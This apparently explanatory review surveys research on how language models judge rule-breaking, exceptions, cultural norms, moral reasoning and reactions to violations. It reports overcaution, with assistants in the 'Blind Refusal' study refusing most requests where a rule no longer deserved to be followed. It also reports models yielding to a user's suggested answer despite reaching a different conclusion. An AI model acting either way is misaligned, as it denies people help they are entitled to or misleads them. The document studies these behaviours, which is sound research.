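| **Wording broken** | A man brings his unruly dog | A blind man brings his well-trained guide dog |
| **Wording obeyed** | A man brings his naughty monkey | Colleagues have dinner, with no animals |

The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and shooting wild animals. For each case, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated how much they agreed that the person "broke the rule".

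A rule's wording and its purpose both affected people's and every model's answers. To check whether the models were just repeating published examples, Nunes and colleagues wrote a second set of stories after the models' training data ended. The effect of wording on people's answers was slightly smaller in the new stories, at 2.78 points on the agreement scale compared with 3.08 in the old ones. Nobody had predicted this. The effect also shrank in all four models, from a range of about 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories to 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones.

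Such a small, unplanned shift would be hard to produce by memorising answers, so it is good evidence that the models can apply the distinction to new text. However, the new text closely resembled the old. In the second restaurant story, a squawking parrot replaces the monkey and a service dog replaces the guide dog. A model that recognised the old story despite these changes could do well even if it couldn't work out the purpose of an unfamiliar rule.

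Later experiments brought the total to 13 models. For most of the reasoning models, more reasoning made no detectable difference, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose when they reasoned longer.

People can agree that someone broke a rule without condemning them. For example, a person can think that a guide dog breaks a "no dogs" rule and that its owner did nothing wrong.

### Justified exceptions and emergencies

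Models seem to be worse at judging exceptions to rules than ordinary cases. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly available models on several sets of moral questions, including MoralExceptQA, which covers when it is acceptable to break a rule. In English, the models reached a weighted F1 (a measure of agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 on common-sense judgements of everyday acts and 0.72 on exceptions. The two sets also differ in other ways, and people may disagree more about exceptions, which would lower the best score any model could reach.

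Recent assistants are also reluctant to act on an exception. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it. In the others, something undermined the rule:

- the authority behind it had no right to impose it;
- its content was unjust or absurd;
- someone was applying it unfairly, for example retroactively;
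- the rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it, such as urgency.

A language model generated the cases, and automated checks removed unsuitable ones, such as those where the injustice was debatable or the user's plan involved forgery. The test covered 18 configurations from seven model families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule no longer deserved to be followed. Their replies discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so the models often refused even when they discussed that reason.

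Refusals like these are poor evidence that a model judged the rule-breaking to be wrong. A doctor may think a patient is entitled to ignore a rule and still decline to help, and an assistant that can't check a user's story has some reason to be careful. GPT-5.4 did the grading, but a preliminary check with Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results.

Reasoning before a decision can make a model more likely to follow a rule, even when doing so may hurt other people. Reblitz-Richardson wrote scenarios in which following the stated rule was more likely to hurt others than breaking it. When OLMo-3 reasoned first, the probability that it would choose to follow the rule rose by 12.3 percentage points. In 44 scenarios, reasoning switched its choice directly between following and breaking the rule, and 42 of those switches were towards following it. In a separate judgement, the model endorsed the action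 it had chosen after reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. OLMo-3 is a small open model, and larger assistants may behave differently.

Engineers of automated cars can specify exceptions to traffic rules in advance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys several ways to do this. In Manas and Paschke's method, each traffic rule has layers of exceptions above it. If the car makes an illegal manoeuvre to avoid a crash, its log records both the violation and the emergency exception that permitted it. The "rulebook" of Censi and colleagues ranks the rules, so that when an ethical rule conflicts with a lower-ranked traffic law, the car follows the ethical rule.

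The survey compares such cases to the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse a human driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A fixed ranking is easier to inspect than a chatbot's verdict, but someone has to foresee each kind of emergency and decide where each rule ranks.

### Ninety societies

All the participants in Strimling and colleagues' experiment were American. Three of the same researchers have since tested whether models know how norms differ between countries, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5, and asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society.

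| Model | Match within a society | Match between societies | Estimated size of differences, as a share of the real size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The matches are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The models were good at telling which scenarios people within a society find more acceptable, but bad at telling which societies find a given scenario more acceptable. They also underestimated how much the societies differ.

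A model that gave every country identical ratings could still do well within each one, because shouting at a funeral is worse than eating at a party almost everywhere. A good score on American norms might therefore reflect knowledge of what most societies share more than knowledge of the United States.

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's match between societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over things they consider vulgar. If so, the models may know little about how countries differ on rolling through a red light at night, unless people often write about it. This is a guess, because the survey had no traffic scenarios.

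All four models also overestimated how strict people were, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points. They were poor at estimating how ratings had changed over about twenty years, which could be checked against an earlier survey for 26 of the societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46 to 52% of scenarios, less than the 56% they would have got by always answering "more permissive". Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%.

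When the prompt named no country, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia. A user in Hanoi who asks whether something is acceptable without saying where she is may get an answer that reflects another country's norms.

The survey's participants were not representative of their countries, and on average 70% of each sample were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its match with the students' ratings was only 0.30, so the make-up of the samples probably isn't the main problem. The study can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

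*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people within a single culture disagree, so a national average is a simplification. It also found that the country and the situation shifted judgements more than the age or gender of the people involved.

### The same question in another language

Asking in the local language helps a little. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in 16 societies with translated questions. The models had underestimated the differences between societies, and translation removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall, depending on the model. The added differences weren't always correct. For example, Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between their answers in either English or Arabic.

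Farid and colleagues looked at the models' own verdicts in six languages. The obvious worry about such a comparison is that most moral test questions were written in English and labelled by English speakers. They therefore included UNIMORAL, a collection whose labels come from native speakers of each language. English still did best:

| Language | Agreement with native speakers (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
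| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these gaps, because on a set of questions originally written in Chinese, the models did best in Russian (0.51) and slightly better in English than in Chinese. The models seem to judge less reliably in some languages, rather than changing their verdicts to suit each language's culture, which should keep their agreement with native speakers similar across languages. Part of the gap could also come from the labels, if speakers of some languages agreed less with one another. The models included the 2026 families Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but all were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial assistants may do better in Hindi.

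### Norms on video

In all of these tests, someone has already described the situation in words, including details such as an empty road or a bleeding passenger. A robot or self-driving car has to detect these details itself and work out which of them matter.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models' judgment of norms with 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The model picks the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five justifications. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored up to 25.3%.

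Misperceiving the video doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' explanations for 100 representative questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. Replacing the video with a detailed written description didn't close the gap either. The best model then scored 41.5%. But a description can leave out a detail needed to judge the norm, and an explanation based on a misread scene may look like bad reasoning.

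The test may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. The models received one frame per second, joined into a single image, which is a poor substitute for watching someone move. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and human validators had to agree on the correct answers, so the human score was bound to be high. The newest models in the test date from spring 2025, so their scores don't measure how well today's models perform.

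More recently, in *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use a physical norm to work out which object a person means in tasks such as tidying and serving. For instance, if a guest asks a robot waiter for a cup, and there is a clean one on the shelf and a used one on the table, the guest presumably wants the clean one. Even the strongest models they tested had trouble identifying the right object consistently.

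## Do models give good reasons for their verdicts?

A model can reach a sensible verdict and still explain it badly. In an invented case, a man tells an assistant that his sister was bleeding heavily and that he drove her to hospital through a red light, after slowing down and seeing that nobody was crossing. He asks whether that was wrong. The assistant replies, "Yes, because running a red light puts other people at risk."

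The reason supports the verdict, since putting people at risk counts against an act. But it covers little of what matters, leaving out the bleeding, the care he took at the junction and the option of calling an ambulance. It also may not have produced the verdict. Suppose he asks again in a new conversation and adds that roadworks had closed the road he was crossing, so there was nobody to hit. If the assistant still answers "Yes", but now explains that what he did was against the law, the verdict probably never depended on the risk to others.

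Support, coverage and causal role need different tests. A researcher can check support by comparing the reason with the verdict, which is all that MoralDial's explanation score does. Checking coverage requires a list of what a good answer should mention. Testing whether a reason produced the verdict requires changing the case or the model's reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

### A marking scheme written by philosophers

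*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests coverage with 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by experts in moral philosophy. In 58.6% of the dilemmas the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked them an unappealing meal. In the others it must act alone, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every scheme.

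Some criteria concern whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly and explains how the considerations bear on each other. Others concern whether it helps the person decide and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). The score is

100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight,

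ignoring the minus signs. This invented scheme marks the reply to the man with the bleeding sister.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply earn the points? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that other road users could be hurt | +3 | Yes |
| Recognises that the sister needed urgent treatment | +3 | No |
| Considers whether slowing down and looking reduced the risk | +2 | No |
| Mentions calling an ambulance as an alternative | +2 | No |
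| Advises him to lie if the police ask about it | −2 | Yes, by not doing so |

The reply scores 100 × (3 + 2)/12, or about 42, although it ignores the emergency. Real schemes have far more criteria, and fewer than one in ten of these has a negative weight, so a reply gains less by leaving things out.

Another model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. On a sample of 7,176 decisions, it agreed slightly more closely with a human expert than a second expert did (an F1 of 0.77 compared with 0.75). Chiu and colleagues used it to mark 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on half of the dilemmas. It marked both the reasoning the models wrote before answering and their final answers.

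| What the criteria cover | Criteria satisfied by the reasoning | Criteria satisfied by the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Connecting and weighing considerations | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at connecting and weighing considerations. Avoiding harmful advice is easier in one respect, because a response can do it by giving no advice. Larger models did not reliably outperform smaller ones from the same family, and scores for the reasoning were almost uncorrelated with results on well-known mathematics and coding benchmarks.

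The lower scores for the reasoning may be misleading because developers of closed models usually show outsiders only a generated summary of it, which leaves things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 for its visible reasoning and 74.3 for its final answers, so it could evidently produce many points that the visible reasoning lacked.

Final answers scored 72.3 on average, but it is hard to tell whether that is low. Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write high-quality analyses of about 500 words each for 30 dilemmas. Two sets that argued for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which suggests that the scoring schemes don't favour either conclusion. If these scores are on the same scale as the models' scores, they also suggest that a philosopher's careful analysis gets only slightly more than half the marks. The experts wrote less than the models typically did, which probably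 lowered their scores.

### Asking models to write the scheme

Zhu and Lazar reply that much of the apparent weakness comes from the test, because a model answering an open question need not mention every consideration it could identify. They therefore gave models the experts' task of writing marking schemes, for 100 of the dilemmas. They then used GPT-oss-120b to check whether each model's scheme included the moral point behind each expert criterion.

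| Model | Experts' points covered by the model's scheme | Score of the model's open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The comparison shows that leaving a consideration out of an answer doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise it. The man with the bleeding sister doesn't want 23 separate points, so a good adviser would choose among them.

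The small models make the result harder to interpret. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have about as much knowledge of what matters morally as a frontier model, or a broad criterion such as "considers everyone affected" might get credit for several specific points that the model would never have produced. The small models did much worse in the open answers, which are what users see.

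Zhu and Lazar also counted points that appeared in only one of the two schemes. Over 100 dilemmas and 11 models, the models' schemes contained 5,748 such points, 2.26 times the 2,542 in the experts' schemes. The selection of dilemmas favoured the experts, because Zhu and Lazar had picked those where the experts' schemes seemed to add most.

But most of the models' extra points were about how to reason rather than what is at stake. Practical wisdom and framing made up 2,559 of them, and uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective another 829. For consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of roles, the combined totals were close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the extra content may not count as moral considerations.

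Their remaining argument is about the wording of the experts' criteria. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts that each criterion should describe something most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. Some criteria are stricter, for example because they combine two requirements or add a word like "honestly". GPT-5.4 judged that 5,043 of 11,450 criteria (44%) broke the rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

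Looser criteria are easier to meet, so the rise is unsurprising, but the new criteria are useful only if they still distinguish good reasoning from bad. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the test may have become too easy. Chiu and colleagues had experts write both good and deliberately weak analyses, and marking those with the rewritten criteria would help to show which explanation is right.

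The reply also depends heavily on models as judges. GPT-oss-120b decided what counted as covering a point. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models under test, matched the experts' criteria with the models', listed the points unique to each side and decided which criteria broke the rule. In a comparison of three model judges, all of them rated the experts' criteria as the least general. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but models often make the same mistakes, as they did in Strimling and colleagues' experiment. It would be more convincing if philosophers made these decisions without knowing whether an expert or a model had written each criterion.

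Zhu and Lazar's evidence is strongest on whether models can list relevant considerations when asked. They acknowledge that marking schemes don't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the analysis, and that their results don't settle whether models reach verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

### Finding what matters without a hint

People who write moral dilemmas usually make the problem easier for a model to spot, because they cut irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to it. An unedited account of a drive might mention that it was raining, that the radio was playing jazz, that the driver's glasses were in her bag and that the light ahead had turned red. The reader would have to work out that the glasses matter and the jazz doesn't.

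Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), again including Lazar, studied this skill in two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*. For each of 12 short stories, six models and a group of people without philosophical training listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information that might be relevant. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared the responses in pairs.

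On stories from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than people at anything, and four did significantly better at listing the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues then prepared 12 new stories that left out morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than people at listing the features, and none did significantly better.

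The size of the reversal can be worked out from the statistical model they used, which gives each system a strength β relative to the human responses. The probability that an assessor prefers the system's response is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which corresponds to a fall from 53% to 41% in how often assessors would prefer its list.

Four models did better than people at naming further facts worth knowing about the published stories, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on the new ones. In the account of the drive, one such fact might be how well the driver can see without her glasses. Naming such a fact on request is easier than realising mid-conversation that one should ask about it before giving a verdict.

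The irrelevant details may not fully explain the reversal. The published stories could have been in the models' training data, so using new stories also removed any benefit from memory. Kilov and colleagues kept only the best human response to each story, which set a high standard in both experiments. Responses from professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than those of other people. Either the philosophers had no advantage on everyday cases, or the assessors, who were ordinary members of the public, didn't recognise it. All six models are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning about test design than as a measurement of current assistants.

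In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence published between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one tested verdicts and 48% prompted models for justifications, but only three (4%) tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. They judged that only one required models to find the morally relevant details in raw information. Three quarters compared verdicts with a reference answer, while 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues argue for more tests of reasonableness, because thoughtful people can disagree about a case without any of them being mistaken.

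### Competence and imitation

Even a model that mentions everything relevant might be repeating what people usually write about such cases. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in their *Nature* article, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable moral answers whatever the cause, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

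UAB Reporter (2026) explains the argument with help from the philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors. Models' training text includes the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar question could come from either reasoning or recall. Better tests would use questions that no model has seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One proposed case involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

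Haas and colleagues also want testers to change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but normally fine when planning a surprise party, so the verdict should depend on that detail but not on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. They recommend repeating each question in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed.

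This argument shows that good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that models lack competence. May doesn't believe that current systems have it but thinks future ones might. If a model's verdicts on unfamiliar cases changed when a relevant detail changed, and otherwise stayed the same, it would be hard to say what the model was failing to do, though such tests can't completely rule out imitation.

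In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied relevant and irrelevant details in the same experiment. They tested nine models on three decisions a model might face at work. In one, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. They used five price levels, with five wordings of each, and ran every combination 100 times.

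Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest, as one would expect if the customer's finances affected the decision. Across the three scenarios, most models' choices either changed steadily with the stakes or stayed the same. But rewording a scenario while keeping the stakes constant changed how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one case.

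Libert and colleagues conclude that none of the models expresses a coherent policy across the three scenarios. That seems right for these cases, but they designed each one to have two defensible options, and wording matters most in close cases.

### Principled language

Another possible sign of imitation is that models give the same lofty kind of reason whatever the case. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At the lowest stage, a person might stop at a red light to avoid a fine. At a middle stage, they might stop out of respect for the law, and at the highest, they might follow a general principle such as not endangering strangers.

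Thirteen models responded to six classic moral dilemmas, and other models classified their reasons by stage of moral development. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of more than 600 responses, compared with about 20% typically for humans. Each model also reasoned at roughly the same stage across all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning from training that rewards it.

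There are more ordinary explanations. An assistant advising strangers has good reason to appeal to principles, and a model whose answers are already near the top stage can't vary much. All thirteen models were post-trained assistants, and the experiment didn't include their pretrained-only versions, so it couldn't show that post-training was the cause.

Kasat and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons but made choices more typical of a lower stage. This mismatch doesn't show that the choices contradicted the reasons, which would be more worrying. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can defend either action. For example, someone could appeal to principle to justify either driving an injured passenger through a red light or stopping. To establish a contradiction, a researcher would have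 to check whether each reason supports the choice that follows it.

### Does the reasoning lead to the verdict?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the verdict. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. Results from mathematics may therefore not carry over to moral questions.

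In 30 moral dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of three models with an argument that an expert had written for the opposite action. The models changed their choice 80.7 to 92.3% of the time. When the expert's argument favoured the action the model had already chosen, the choice changed only 1.3 to 9.6% of the time.

So the text a model reasons with can have a large effect on its answer. The experiment doesn't fully support Chiu and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning is likely to be faithful. An argument for one side makes its conclusion obvious, so a model could adopt that conclusion without weighing any of the considerations. A better test would add or remove a single consideration, such as the sister's bleeding, without stating the conclusion. The experiment also can't show what shaped the reasoning the models wrote themselves.

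In their experiment on social pressure, Kim and Flanigan also examined how the models reasoned after a suggestion about what experts or most people thought. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the model reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning but still gave the suggested answer. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the suggestion had become part of the reasoning.

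Reasoning like this can support the verdict, and even help produce it, although it began with someone's unsupported claim about what experts think. For example, if a user says that most driving instructors would excuse the man with the bleeding sister, the assistant might write three sensible paragraphs about emergencies that it would not have written otherwise. The exact percentages deserve caution because the analysis relies on the answers labelled correct in the benchmark, which the models had matched no better than chance on moral questions.

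Models can also switch between ethical theories as they reason toward a verdict. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. At each step, a separate model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the text drew on each. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55.4 to 57.7% of transitions from one step to the next, for example from a concern with duties to a concern with consequences.

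These switches are less dramatic than they sound. The leading theory typically averaged fewer than 30 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could put another theory ahead. The prompt also asked for several perspectives at the third step, where all three models moved towards consequences.

Huang, Kwak and An report low "faithfulness" scores of about 0.19 out of 1, but their score measures whether switches between theories are justified, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. Reasoning without a switch automatically scores 1. For Llama, 17.7% of responses had no switch, which accounts for nearly all of its average score of 0.191, so the scoring model must have scored the actual switches close to 0. Yet human annotators who checked a sample of switches called them logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. Because the scoring model and the annotators disagree so much, the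 low scores are poor evidence of bad reasoning.

A related experiment in the same paper does test whether instructions for reasoning affect verdicts. Six OpenAI models agreed with the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory. When the prompt restricted them to one of five theories, agreement fell to 53.4% on average across the theories. The instructions therefore affected the verdicts, and mixing theories seems to have helped.

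Readers are unreliable judges of reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) introduced errors into chains of moral reasoning about situations shown in images, then measured whether people detected the errors, agreed with the reasoning and trusted it. Trust was closely related to agreement, but both were only weakly related to detecting the errors. A reader who already thinks running a red light is wrong may therefore accept a faulty argument against it.

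### Can a model rank its values?

If a model reached its verdicts by weighing moral values, its choices should be transitive, meaning that they fit some ranking of how bad different violations are. A model's choices would not be transitive if it judged injuring a stranger worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend worse than defacing a temple, and defacing a temple worse than injuring a stranger. The model might give a plausible reason for each judgement, but no ranking would fit all three.

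*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick make transitive moral choices. The tests ran between January and April 2026 and used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The models compared all 21 pairs and chose the morally worse violation in each. Six sets of descriptions ranged from the most to the least serious, and each model judged every set with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

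A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that a model judges *x* worse than *y*. They applied three standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 | GPT-5.2, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking, with *P*(*x*, *y*) at least 0.5 whenever *x* ranks above *y* | 36 | 10 |
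| Strict | One ranking, with *P*(*x*, *y*) at least 0.9 | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture | Choices that could come from drawing on several rankings at random | 13 | 5 |

The mixture standard allows for a model that represents different moral outlooks, but it is demanding in its own way. Among other things, it requires that

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1

for any three violations. If a model always judges *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, every ranking it draws on must put *x* above *z*. A model that then chooses *x* over *z* only half the time has a total of 1.5 and fails, although it meets the weak standard.

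The choices met the weak standard in 36 of 60 sets, far more often than chance would predict, so they clearly have some structure. If a model favoured one side of each pair at random, the probability that its 21 preferences would fit a single ranking is only 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%.

However, that structure does not necessarily come from moral values. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A strong tendency to choose the first option could produce a neat ranking on its own if the values always appeared in the same sequence.

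Averaging each model's choices over all the sets and both orders hid most of this. In the averages Wasson and colleagues calculated, four of the five models met the weak and mixture standards, and their rankings were similar, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But Gemini's choices had not met the mixture standard in any individual set, and the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match any ranking from their individual sets. A researcher who saw only the averages might therefore wrongly conclude that the models share a stable moral hierarchy.

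A ranking that changes with the seriousness of the violations isn't necessarily a fault, because a grave betrayal can be worse than a minor injury. People also rated the severity of the violations and assigned a value to each description, and the models may have interpreted some descriptions differently. The effect of option order is harder to excuse, though people show order effects in moral choices too.

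All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method reads the probabilities of the first word or symbol in the reply. Reasoning might make the rankings steadier, but testing that would require reading the choices from the full replies.

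## Do models know how people respond to violations?

A violation has no consequences for the violator until somebody responds to it, and how bad the act was only partly determines whether anybody will. For example, if a camera catches a car running a red light, the owner gets a fine in the mail, but if the only witness is a pedestrian, she may glare at the driver, mention it to someone later, or forget about it.

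When a driver runs a red light, another person's reaction is harder to predict than the fine, because no traffic code specifies it. The reaction also gives the driver less information. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), everyday sanctions are typically signals such as silence, avoidance and exclusion, which often don't reveal which rule somebody broke. A model that has learned to associate red lights with the police may therefore have learned little about how neighbours, colleagues or passers-by enforce a norm.

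### Who does nothing

Rai and colleagues tested this knowledge with NormReact, a collection of 450 everyday violations drawn from *Social Chemistry 101*. Each of 871 Americans rated three scenarios, giving about six sets of answers per scenario. The raters judged how the violator would feel and how three kinds of observer would feel and respond: strong ties (family and close friends), weak ties (co-workers, acquaintances and distant friends) and strangers.

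For both the "would" and the "should" question, raters chose from eight responses, ranging from physical confrontation to celebration. The more distant the observer was, the more often raters chose doing nothing.

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tie | 22% | 35% |
| Weak tie | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Strangers were the observers least likely to act, but raters expected them to feel the most anger, contempt and disgust. These emotions made up 65% of strangers' expected feelings, compared with 47% for strong ties.

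Rai and colleagues attribute this to standing, the recognised right to object. A driver's sister can tell her to slow down, but a stranger who bangs on the car window may be breaking a norm herself. Raters also expected people with strong ties to the violator to share some of the shame or guilt (about 19% of their feelings, compared with 9% for strangers), so the sister might apologise to a cyclist the driver frightened.

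### A harsher picture

The six models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. The models predicted too much intervention, mainly gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected observers to do nothing. The open models overestimated gossip among weak ties by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also left out most of the shame and guilt that people expected a violator's family and friends to feel.

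However, the three closed models and GPT-OSS-20B matched part of the human pattern, as their answers shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

The open models may have predicted more punishment partly because they overestimated how wrong the situations were. Although every scenario came with a rule condemning the behaviour, the raters considered only 73% of the situations morally wrong, and people have no reason to punish an act that seems fine to them. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose ratings of wrongness were similar to people's, and still less for Claude, which rated the situations as less wrong than people did.

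### Two ways to be wrong about strangers

Rai and colleagues also gave the models the easier task of predicting whether an observer would react with condemning emotions, or impose any sanction at all. Precision is the share of predicted reactions that match the human answers, and recall is the share of reactions in the human answers that the model predicts. For strangers, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96.

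Suppose strangers react in 60 of 100 cases. The table shows roughly what those figures would mean, compared with a program that always predicts a reaction.

| | Claude | Llama | Always predicts a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions it finds, out of 60 | 44 | 58 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 40 | 11 | 26 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

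F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

By F1 the two models look much alike, and in this example neither does much better than the program that pays no attention to the case. But they would mislead a user in different ways. Llama would often warn her about strangers' reactions that never come, and Claude would more often fail to warn her about real ones. (Rai and colleagues don't specify whether these figures concern strangers' emotions or their actions. Emotions seem likelier, because the models' average F1 for strangers' actions was far lower.)

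That average was 0.48 for what strangers would do, the lowest of the three kinds of observer. For strong and weak ties, the paper gives conflicting averages, 0.8 and 0.7 in one passage but 0.69 and 0.56 in another. In both versions, the average falls as the observer becomes more distant, so the direction of the trend is safer to rely on than its size.

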